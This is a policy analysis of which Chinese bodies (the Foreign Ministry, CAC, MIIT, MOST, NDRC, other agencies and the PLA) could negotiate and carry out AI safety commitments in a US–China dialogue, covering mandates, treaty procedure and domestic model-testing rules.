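# Who can negotiate AI for China: ministries, regulators and the military

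## What a negotiator for China would need

Several parts of the Chinese state and the ruling Communist Party share authority over artificial intelligence (AI). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) conducts the diplomacy. Ministries and regulators write the rules for AI companies, and Party commissions above the ministries set policy. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Party, decides how the armed forces use AI. This arrangement became a practical concern for the United States in 2026, when the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Their first meeting, in Geneva two years earlier, had not led to a lasting channel.

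American officials might want China to promise that its developers will check whether a new frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, helps users make biological weapons before they release it. Or they might want a limit on what a Chinese autonomous weapon may do without a human order. To negotiate either, they need an interlocutor, the official or body that speaks for a government in a negotiation. An interlocutor works from a mandate, which is a set of instructions on what a delegation may discuss and agree to. An interlocutor with a narrow mandate can only listen and report back. Even one with a mandate wide enough to make an agreement may find that the people who would have to change their conduct take orders from someone else.

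The Americans cannot choose their Chinese counterparts alone. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese bodies that make AI policy, Sheehan points out that each side negotiates over whom it will meet as well as over the agenda. Sheehan also warns that outsiders see little of the rivalries inside the Chinese bureaucracy, so parts of any such guide are informed speculation.

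### The Party, the government and the army

In China the Communist Party decides policy and leaves administration to a government under its control. The Party's leader outranks the head of the government at every level down to small towns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The top decision-making body is the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, which Xi Jinping leads as the Party's general secretary. Xi is also president, a post with limited powers of its own, and chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA.

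The government proper is the State Council, China's cabinet. Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Party, runs it with four vice premiers, who mostly manage economic portfolios, and state councillors, who manage other portfolios. Below them are 21 ministries, three commissions of the same rank, the central bank and an audit office. The state councillor posts for foreign and military affairs have been vacant since Xi removed their holders in 2023.

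Under a draft revision of the law on the State Council's organisation, *中华人民共和国国务院组织法(修订草案)* (2023), hosted by NPC Observer, a vice premier can represent the State Council in dealings with foreigners only as part of a unified arrangement. The draft also requires the State Council to carry out the decisions of the Party's central leadership. A vice premier's power to negotiate therefore has to be delegated and does not come automatically with the post.

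China's Foreign Relations Law, in force since July 2023, divides responsibility for foreign affairs among the same bodies. *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), as published by Xinhua, puts all foreign affairs under the Party's leadership (Article 5) and gives strategy and coordination to a "central leading body for foreign affairs" (Article 9). The State Council concludes treaties, and the CMC conducts military exchanges. Other departments conduct international exchanges within their own remits, while the Foreign Ministry guides and coordinates them. This gives the Foreign Ministry some say in how a regulator deals with foreigners, but not in what the regulator requires of Chinese companies.

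Chinese bodies of equal rank cannot issue binding orders to each other, and often cannot even compel each other to coordinate, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *Understanding China's Political System*. All ministries hold the same rank, and so do the provinces. Information moves up and down within each ministry but seldom between ministries. Party bodies and security agencies get cooperation more easily than others. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, has the same rank as the State Council, while the Foreign Ministry is one of the ministries under the State Council. A diplomat who needs something from the PLA therefore has to report up to the State Council, which may have to take the request to the Politburo before the military will help.

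Rank also affects whom foreigners meet. China treats a US cabinet secretary as the equal of a minister, but the officials who can instruct several ministries at once are the vice premiers and state councillors, who rank above ministers. An American secretary who negotiates with a minister may therefore face a counterpart mismatch, in which the two negotiators control different things and one cannot deliver what the other asks. An earlier forum, the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, let the secretaries of state and the treasury meet officials above ministerial rank. It also brought several Chinese agencies into one room, where they talked to each other.

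Part of that 2013 account is out of date. It described a collective leadership in which Xi needed the consensus of six colleagues, but he has since broken with earlier norms by taking third terms in both Party and state posts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the dialogue agreed in 2026, still lists rank among the things the Foreign Ministry lacks.

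Political scientists call this pattern "fragmented authoritarianism". Lieberthal and Lampton (1992), in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, used the term for a system in which authority is fragmented below the very top. Responsibilities are divided among many bodies of similar rank, and a decision often needs the agreement of several of them. Each in effect holds a veto, so they bargain. In this model the top leaders can still act, but an issue that never reaches them can stay stuck.

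Lieberthal acknowledged in the introduction that the evidence for the model came overwhelmingly from economic agencies in the 1980s. Systematic interviews went no higher than vice-minister. AI policy also involves the propaganda, security and military systems, where scholars had much less access or none, so the model is only a reasonable first guess about AI.

Party commissions are the leadership's main way of making ministries work together. Each commission, usually headed by a top leader, sets policy for several ministries. Some regulators are part of a commission. NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) shows that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is the same organisation as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. According to Sheehan, the commissions matter for political direction and approval, while the ministries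 and regulators below them write nearly all the rules on AI.

The army formally serves the Party rather than the country, and Lieberthal called it "virtually a separate state within the Chinese system". Its chain of command joins the government's only in the Party leadership, above all in Xi. By April 2026, a purge that Xi began in 2023 had left only one uniformed officer actively serving on the Central Military Commission (CMC).

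The table lists the bodies with the largest part in AI. The descriptions of their work draw mainly on Sheehan and Asia Society.

| Body | Answers to | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo Standing Committee | Xi, as general secretary | Final decisions for Party, government and army |
| Party commissions | Party leadership | Policy direction across several ministries |
| State Council and vice premiers | Party leadership | The ministries; approval of draft treaties |
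| Foreign Ministry (MFA) | State Council | Diplomacy, including global AI governance |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Binding AI rules; registration of public generative AI services |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | State Council | Economic planning, computing infrastructure, coordination of AI policy |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | State Council | Industry, telecoms, many technical standards |
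| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | State Council; Central Science and Technology Commission | Research programmes; scientific advice to the leadership |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | State Council | Trade talks; China's own export controls |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | State Council; the Party's political and legal commission | Network policing; intelligence, including on cyber vulnerabilities |
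| Central Military Commission (CMC) and PLA | Party leadership | Military AI |

### Three tests of a promise

The United States can rely on a promise from any of these bodies only if the promise is backed by the authority to speak for China, the authority to bind the other bodies concerned, and the capacity to carry out and check what the negotiators agreed.

A negotiator needs a mandate to speak for China. The country's treaty procedure law, which the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes as *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), sets formal rules for that mandate. A representative who signs for the state or the government needs "full powers", a document signed by the premier or the foreign minister. Those two officials do not need one themselves. The head of any other department can normally sign without one only when the agreement is in that department's own name.

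Track II talks are meetings between non-official experts, such as scholars, retired officials and company scientists, often held with their governments' knowledge. The participants have no authority to speak for anybody. They can try out ideas because no government has to honour what they say.

A negotiator would find it harder to get the authority to bind China. Under Article 5 of the treaty law, a department may decide on its own to sign an agreement on matters within its powers. If the matter is of major importance or touches other departments' powers, the State Council decides. A promise to test frontier models before release would touch the CAC's registration system, MIIT's standards and the NDRC's coordinating role, so hardly any worthwhile promise would fall within one ministry's powers. Asia Society concludes that the Foreign Ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget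 to direct the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security or the PLA. A promise about weapons needs a decision from above the State Council, because the State Council cannot give the CMC orders.

Even a promise with Xi's full backing needs people who can carry it out. They have to decide which models it covers, design the tests, set the threshold for a dangerous result, and show the other government enough evidence to be believed. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who know how to evaluate models often lack power over their release, while the agencies with that power lack the skill. It finds no Chinese body with a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks, and much the same problem in the United States, where the government's main testing centre works with AI companies under voluntary arrangements.

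The direct line for warnings of serious AI incidents shows that governments can agree to a measure before they are ready to carry it out. In September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up the line, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree* (2026). In mid-November, public statements still did not identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials may have settled both points in private. If they have not, a warning could arrive with nobody responsible for acting on it.

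Few officials pass all three tests. Sheehan finds that the Chinese officials best placed to engage with Americans often hold little real power, while those with power often lack both the experience and the inclination to engage. The CAC, for example, runs mandatory testing of AI models and has fairly direct access to the top leadership, but it apparently has little practice discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

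A negotiator's power to bind other agencies may matter less if, as Sheehan expects, the most important steps on AI safety, at least for now, are ones that each country takes at home for its own reasons. The dialogue would then be useful mainly for sharing testing methods and news of emerging risks, and a competent regulator with no power over other agencies could handle it well. That seems right for exchanges that require little of either side. But the authority to bind other agencies matters a great deal when a government would accept a limit only if its rival accepted the same one.

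### Treaties, political commitments, joint statements and readouts

Whom a promise binds depends partly on its form. A treaty binds the state in international law, and China's procedure for making one is deliberately slow. The Foreign Ministry, or another department together with it, writes the Chinese draft, and the State Council approves it. Any major change during negotiation must go back to the State Council, so a Chinese delegation has little room to improvise. After a treaty is signed, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decides whether to ratify it if it falls into one of several classes, including political treaties and agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law.

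Regulations in force since January 2023 require officials to report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). The fields listed include security and the economy, so a treaty on frontier models would almost certainly qualify. The 1990 law on concluding treaties does not mention the Central Military Commission (CMC), so the army's consent to a treaty on military AI would presumably have to come through the Party leadership.

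Ratifying an AI treaty would not settle how fully China must implement it. The Foreign Relations Law commits China to fulfil its treaties in good faith, but Article 31 bars implementing them in ways that undermine sovereignty, national security or public interests. That exception is wide for AI because both governments regard the technology as a security matter.

A political commitment is a public undertaking without legal force, so it holds only as long as leaders value their word and tell their subordinates to act on it. One example is the Lima statement of November 2024, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US State Department's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* puts such undertakings in a separate category from international agreements, called "qualifying non-binding instruments".

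In China, the lack of legal force may matter less than elsewhere. The Party is unwilling to submit to legal restraint, as the Congressional Research Service observed in 2013, and officials look first to the Party's instructions. A statement from Xi, if followed by orders to the agencies, could change more than an agreement signed by one ministry.

A joint statement is a single text that both governments have agreed on word for word, so neither can later dispute the wording. It can contain firm political commitments or merely record that the two sides exchanged views.

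Separate readouts offer less, because each government publishes its own account of a meeting, and that account commits at most the government that wrote it. Both sides can be held to the points on which the two accounts match, but often the accounts differ. After the May 2026 summit, the Chinese government announced the AI dialogue as a formal outcome, while the US government had issued no parallel statement when Asia Society wrote its briefing.

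In September, China and the United States described their AI talks differently. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries had already held their first AI dialogue, under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Within two days, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted that the Chinese government did not immediately comment on the White House statements. The Commerce Ministry had placed AI inside talks that it helps to run, where the NDRC, the CAC and the PLA have no obvious place, while the White House had described a separate forum. An American official could not tell from either account which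 Chinese bodies had agreed to take part.

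## The Foreign Ministry

A foreign government that wants to raise AI with China would normally start with the Foreign Ministry. The ministry runs diplomacy for the state, handles contacts between Chinese and foreign leaders, and advises the Party's Central Committee and the State Council on strategy, according to its *Main Responsibilities of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*. The first duty listed in its *Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) 2022 Budget* (2022) is to carry out the Central Committee's foreign policy directives.

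On AI, the Foreign Ministry drafts many of China's international positions, represents China at the United Nations, publishes accounts of meetings and manages the relationship with Washington. After Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced the news, as the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs reported in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The ministry does not regulate AI models, test them or command troops.

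The Foreign Ministry shares even the diplomatic work with other bodies. Sheehan finds that ethics principles from expert committees under the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) influenced the wording of China's main statement on AI governance, issued in 2023. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of MOST and former AI scientist, to Britain's AI Safety Summit that year. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing went to the Paris summit in 2025.

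### The two departments that could lead

Two departments in the ministry could claim a role in AI talks with the United States. One handles relations with the United States as a whole, according to the ministry's *The Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs*. It manages diplomatic contacts, delivers official complaints and coordinates policy towards the countries in its region. The other, the Department of Arms Control, works on disarmament, non-proliferation, export control and global security, and organises treaty negotiations in those fields, according to its page on the ministry's website.

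The North American department, then under Yang Tao, led the Chinese side at the 2024 Geneva talks. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the meeting mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had treated earlier talks on climate. The American team, under the National Security Council and the State Department, came to discuss AI risks and misuse. Officials who manage the relationship can find a cordial meeting useful even if it produces no agreement on safeguards. They also have to weigh AI against the two countries' other disputes, so a quarrel over trade or Taiwan could easily spoil the talks.

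Arms control officials have more practice with the questions that a limit on AI would raise, such as what an agreement covers and how each side will check on the other. Sun Xiaobo, director-general of the arms control department, deals with bodies such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization. Sun met its head in 2023, according to a news list from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

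The ministry has since given this department a larger role in AI. Sheehan reports that Arms Control now coordinates AI policy across the ministry and that its head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. Sun spoke under that title at a meeting in Xi'an in August 2026, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends the Convening* (2026). The ministry already had a coordinator for cyber policy, Wang Lei, whose work appeared on the same department's news page. The department also keeps the ministry's collection of AI positions, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, which lists seven documents from November 2022 to September 2025 on subjects from ethics to military AI.

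If the Foreign Ministry heads the Chinese delegation in the new dialogue, Sheehan expects its Arms Control Department to lead the talks and thinks this would be an improvement on 2024. It probably would be for discussions of dangerous capabilities or autonomous weapons. But some arguments would come up whoever led. The Chinese side objected strongly in 2024 to American restrictions on AI chips, and export control is part of the Arms Control Department's remit. Much of China's recent AI diplomacy has also aimed to produce texts that as many governments as possible will support, while a deal with Washington on testing would need narrower and more technical language.

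### From a statement of principles to a treaty

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, highlights two of the Initiative's principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026): respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN. The Initiative also calls for rules based on broad consensus rather than rules written by a small group of countries. It is a Chinese statement and does not commit any other government.

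China then took one part of the Initiative, help for developing countries, to the United Nations. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus China's resolution on cooperation in AI capacity-building, which means helping countries obtain the infrastructure, skills and data they need to use AI. China counted 143 co-sponsors, according to its delegation's statement to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言* (2024). In late September China and Zambia held a follow-up meeting at the UN, where China presented a plan of ten actions it would take. The delegation also encouraged the chemical weapons body to promote discussion of AI and chemical security, a subject close to the American concern about models that help people make weapons.

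The resolution is not legally binding, but it gave Chinese diplomats a subject they can keep raising at the UN. China and Zambia co-chair a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which met in New York in May 2026. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, chaired the meeting with the Zambian ambassador, and a vice-minister of MOST, Chen Jiachang, spoke, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation in AI Capacity Building* (2026). The diplomats would need a ministry like MOST to carry out any promise of joint research or training.

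The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists its issuers as the World AI Conference in Shanghai and the high-level meeting held alongside it. The plan presents AI as a potential international public good that brings opportunities and risks on a new scale. It is a conference document that no government has to carry out.

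At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, as Outlook Business reported in *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

A year later the proposal became a treaty. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed it for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and 29 countries, including China, became founding members. Xi announced the organisation the next day, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Eight more countries had joined by early August. On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decided to ratify the agreement. Three days later Guo said that the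 organisation had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify, Xinhua reported.

Guo also made clear that WAICO was still being set up. It formally has a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, but in August it was still settling its leadership, according to SESEC. SESEC's list of 37 members includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa but no member of the G7 group of rich democracies. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as building AI capacity, matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it, and supporting the UN. These don't include the guidelines that Ma had described as the first task. Guo, too, spoke in November of practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries.

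WAICO is therefore an unlikely place to negotiate limits on American and Chinese frontier models. It does show that the Foreign Ministry can deliver an agreement quickly, since ratification came less than four months after Wang signed. But conditions were unusually favourable. The premier had proposed the organisation and Xi had announced it. Neither SESEC's account nor the ministry's own, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), mentions any new duty for AI developers or armed forces, so as far as outsiders can tell, no Chinese regulator or general had to give anything up.

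### The UN as the main channel

Chinese diplomats insist in nearly every forum that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Sun repeated the position in Xi'an. In September 2026 a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. Guo reaffirmed the UN's role and added that China was willing to keep talking to Washington through the dialogue and other channels, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States did not endorse a UN-centred approach at the 2024 talks, as Geopolitechs points out.

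The position suits China because every country has one vote in the General Assembly. China can probably gather wide support there, at least for a text about aid, since its 2024 resolution had 143 co-sponsors. The position also lets the ministry answer an American proposal for a two-country rule by arguing that global rules need wider consent. This objection may be sincere, since many governments resent rules made without them, but the ministry could also use it to put off a request that Chinese regulators or the army disliked.

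WAICO fits this position awkwardly because it operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global noted in *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China answers that the new organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter and will support the UN's work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative. SESEC sees WAICO as the product of years of Chinese effort to build an alternative to existing rules. In practice, the ministry seems to use "main channel" loosely enough to allow both an organisation that China hosts and direct talks with the United States.

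China's influence in these forums also depends on its AI industry. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would gain little support without models that people around the world want to use. It cites Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which drew attention just before WAICO's launch. If this is right, Chinese diplomats' standing abroad depends partly on companies that the Foreign Ministry does not regulate.

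### What the ministry can promise

The Foreign Ministry has clearer authority to speak for China than any other ministry. As foreign minister, Wang can sign a treaty without full powers, and his seat on the Politburo gives him more weight than the post alone would. The department heads who would do most of the negotiating do not share that rank. The ministry also does not always hold the mandate on AI, since the first round of the new dialogue took place within the trade talks.

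The ministry has much less power to bind anyone else. Its Arms Control Department works with other departments on treaty compliance, so compliance is largely up to those departments. Its diplomats could take home an American request for model testing and argue for it, but the regulators would have to agree or a leader above them would have to order it. Diplomats also present China's position on military AI, but they cannot make the PLA follow it. Disarmament ambassador Shen Jian presented that position at the UN in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

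Others would also do most of the work of carrying out a promise. Arms control officials could negotiate how each government will check the other's tests, but they would need technical staff from elsewhere to run the tests and judge the results. A duty officer at the Foreign Ministry could take an American warning on the new incident line, but someone else would have to work out which Chinese systems were at risk and order a company to act.

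Foreign ministries everywhere depend on other agencies in this way. The US State Department does not regulate American AI companies or command troops either. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the United States partly made up for this by having the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates departments, co-lead its delegation with the State Department. China brought several regulators and the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission.

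For civilian AI, China and the United States differ in degree, and some of the differences favor China. Beijing might be able to enforce a testing promise from Xi more easily than Washington could enforce a similar promise of its own, because the CAC, the internet regulator, already makes companies test their models, while Washington relies on voluntary arrangements. But foreigners have no way to see whether other agencies support a Chinese diplomat's offer. According to Sheehan, after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership gave the NDRC, the planning body, the job of coordinating AI policy but never announced this, and it is unclear how the coordination works.

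The gap is wider for military AI. The State Department and the Pentagon both report to the president, and National Security Council staff routinely bring their officials together. But if a Chinese diplomat accepted a limit on autonomous weapons without the Party leadership's approval, neither the foreign minister nor the premier could make the military comply.

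## The ministries and regulators that control AI at home

Civilian agencies would have to carry out most Chinese promises about AI. As of 4 November 2026, China still had no single national AI law for them to work under, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The NDRC, the planning body, had said in July that it would speed up the legislation, ITHome reported.

An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI. It commits the state to support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it does not specify what developers must test or which agency may stop a release. Agencies set those details in their own rules, which they usually issue jointly. An agency can therefore change a requirement without waiting for the legislature, provided its co-signers agree. China would find it much easier to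 keep a promise that fits an existing rule than one that requires new powers.

### The CAC and its filing system

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also the office of a Party commission, has led the writing and enforcement of these rules. Sheehan lists its regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. The most important for a foreign negotiator is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, from July 2023. Seven agencies signed it: the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT, MOST, the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of Education and the broadcasting regulator. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and, according to Zou and Zhang, mainly address the safety and security of content.

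A company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's security and file it with the CAC. Under technical requirements published in 2024, the company itself had to check a random sample of at least 1,000 answers and find at least 90% of them acceptable. It then submits the results to the provincial CAC office, which passes the case to Beijing. Asia Society calls this system the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI services in China.

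The content rules show that the CAC built the system to stop chatbots from undermining existing controls on what people may read and write online. A model could therefore pass easily and still help someone make a weapon. In 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, organised inspections of models and services that had already completed filing or registration, according to National Business Daily's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau found that most operators still focused on making models say fewer wrong things and had little verifiable control over outputs or the flow of data. Some had bought security equipment and never used it. The bureau concluded that filing is a condition of entering the market and does not prove that a model is safe.

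Over the past two years or so, the CAC and its subordinate bodies have begun to look beyond content and have taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, as Sheehan notes. Two of those bodies published version 2.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI in nuclear, biological and chemical fields, and it introduced a way of grading risks. According to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), version 3.0 followed in September 2026 and extended the framework to AI agents and open-source models. The framework guides the people who write technical standards, and a risk it lists becomes a condition of filing only after someone turns it into a test.

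The labelling rules show how the CAC enforces its requirements. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden marks in the files. Mills reports that in 2026 the CAC penalised several apps for breaking the rules, including Jianying and Jimeng AI. Both belong to ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, so the CAC is willing to penalise big firms. But a missing label is far easier to detect than a dangerous capability.

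In talks with foreign governments, the CAC could credibly promise to add a test to its filing system and could explain to American officials how its testing works, but it could not promise anything about models outside the system or about the armed forces. Its inexperience with foreign officials would also be a disadvantage, although it dealt often with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when they still hoped to enter the Chinese market.

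### MIIT: standards, devices and ethics review

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) deals with AI mostly where companies build it into products. It also co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them. China had nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to MIIT vice-minister Xin Guobin (Yan, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*).

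MIIT can also keep a device off the telecoms network. In a 2026 notice, it set out requirements for phones, tablets and wearables sold with a built-in AI agent, software that can use tools and carry out tasks by itself. The notice calls for risk assessment and for testing before a device gets network access. It does not cover models that a company runs on its own internal network. 极客网's *从智能体终端管控新规看* (2026) acknowledges this limit, even though it uses the notice to promote a security company's products.

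In July 2026 Chinese authorities started building a safety benchmark for AI models, aimed at problems such as data leaks and invented facts, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The industry and information technology field has its own AI safety evaluation framework for 2026. A research institute under MIIT used it that autumn to test whether models flatter their users, 财闻's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) reported. These tests are useful, and American developers run similar ones, but they do not yet measure whether a model could help with a biological weapon.

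MIIT's newest power is over ethics review, in which a committee examines a sensitive research project before it goes ahead. The ministry took the lead when the government made ethics review a regulation for AI in 2025. Xin said in August 2026 that several cities were being organised to carry out reviews. Unlike CAC filing, ethics review can apply to research that never becomes a public service. It depends heavily on committees inside the institutions that want to do the research.

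MIIT could offer the United States common standards for AI products or an exchange of information about faulty devices, but it would need the CAC for any promise about chatbots.

### What MOST lost in 2023

Ten years ago the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) would have been the obvious Chinese counterpart on AI. It was probably the main drafter of the 2017 national AI development plan, and it led the plan's implementation. It also started the push for mandatory ethics review.

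The Party reorganised the ministry in March 2023. MOST became the office of a revived Party commission on science and technology and lost several of its government functions. The agriculture ministry took over agricultural research, and MIIT took over planning for high-tech industry and the supervision of high-tech zones. MOST kept mainly strategy, the reform of the research system and efforts to replace foreign technologies that China cannot yet make.

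Sheehan finds that MOST has had less to do with domestic AI rules since the reorganisation. For example, MOST and nine other agencies issued general rules on the ethics review of scientific research in autumn 2023, which covered some kinds of AI, but MIIT led the ethics review rules written specifically for AI two years later. People in China told Sheehan that MOST was meant to become "the OSTP of China", a reference to the White House office that advises the president on science, although MOST has a larger role in research funding than that office.

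MOST is therefore better suited to hearing American concerns than to guaranteeing Chinese commitments. For example, American officials who wanted China's leaders to know that AI systems were starting to automate AI research could reach them through the ministry's scientific advisers. The ministry could also promise joint research and deliver it, but it could not make a company test a model.

### The NDRC as coordinator

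Before 2023, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC)'s main role in AI policy was planning China's computing infrastructure, including a project to move data processing to the west of the country. It took on an unannounced coordinating role after ChatGPT arrived. ChatGPT alarmed the leadership about the American lead, following two years in which Beijing had cracked down on its technology companies. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group for this coordination but could not confirm it. There is some public evidence of the new role, as the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key AI regulations since mid-2023.

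The NDRC also leads "AI Plus", the plan that the State Council issued in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. In November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said the plan would give priority to dangerous and dirty work such as mining and disaster relief, Yicai reported. Wang also said the government would keep building national test sites for AI in manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine. The commission thus has a strong interest in getting models into use, which could conflict with a promise to hold some of them back.

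Wang spoke about safety at the same press conference. National Business Daily reported that the government would speed up a comprehensive AI law and write safety standards for every stage of a system's life. The NDRC would support regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision and with more room for error. Wang also said the government would get agencies to accept each other's inspection results and push developers to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities. These are plans, and the one for agencies to accept each other's results suggests that they often don't now.

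Some of this could carry over into talks with Washington. Wang called for countries to cooperate on safety standards, vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency response, according to Sina Finance. The new incident channel with the United States has a similar purpose, although Wang spoke of multilateral cooperation and did not mention the channel.

The NDRC could promise to bring the other agencies together and push for a rule they would all follow, but it could not judge a model's capabilities. Asia Society describes the NDRC's AI work as mostly about data centres and industrial policy, with frontier safety outside its focus.

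### Police, intelligence, trade and data agencies

The Ministry of Public Security inspects networks and fights cybercrime. Its cybersecurity bureau runs a system that grades companies' networks by how much protection they need. The ministry could help trace criminals who misuse a model, and its 2026 inspections show that it will check services after the CAC has allowed them onto the market.

The Ministry of State Security is China's foreign intelligence service and takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. It may know more than any civilian regulator about what AI models can do in a cyberattack, but it also has the strongest reasons to keep that knowledge from Americans.

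The National Data Administration, created under the NDRC in 2023, promotes the sharing and trading of data. It took over some of the CAC's powers over data, and its first director came from the CAC. It struggles even at home, where companies have reportedly resisted its efforts to list the data they hold. It would matter in talks about training data but hardly at all in talks about weapons.

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) controls exports. In October 2026, it and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted and prohibited exports (商务部, 2026), and they took public comments until 15 November. Until the revised list takes effect, anyone who wants to sell or license one of these technologies abroad has to register first.

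The proposed export controls are stricter for more dangerous technology. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities, Xinhua reported. It would also restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). A model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would exceed that threshold.

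MOFCOM could therefore offer the United States something concrete on the spread of dangerous AI tools. But Asia Society notes that the NDRC and other higher-ranking bodies can step in when a case involves strategic technology or national security. They appear to have already done so with AI companies that tried to restructure overseas.

### Whom to meet about what

Sheehan matches possible subjects for a US–China dialogue to the Chinese bodies that know most about them. The table lists his choices, and the last column adds what each body would still need from others.

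| Subject | Sheehan's suggested counterpart | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and standards for frontier models | CAC and its subordinate bodies | Technical help from other ministries; leave to work with foreigners |
| AI policy as a whole | NDRC | Regulators to write and enforce the rules |
| Where AI science is heading; long-term effects | MOST | A regulator to act on the advice |
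| Applications and industry standards | MIIT | The CAC, for services open to the public |
| Global and UN governance | Foreign Ministry and the Party's foreign affairs commission | Domestic agencies to carry out what it signs |

Vice Premier He Lifeng was the natural choice to lead the Chinese delegation, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent appeared to be in charge on the American side and the two already handled economic issues together. Sheehan argues that the NDRC should be the lead agency under He Lifeng. It already coordinates AI policy, and it is unusually well connected, so its officials would have several ways to ask for a decision. He Lifeng ran the commission until 2023, and its current head, Zheng Shanjie, is his protégé. A second vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, formally oversees it, and both vice premiers work under Premier Li Qiang.

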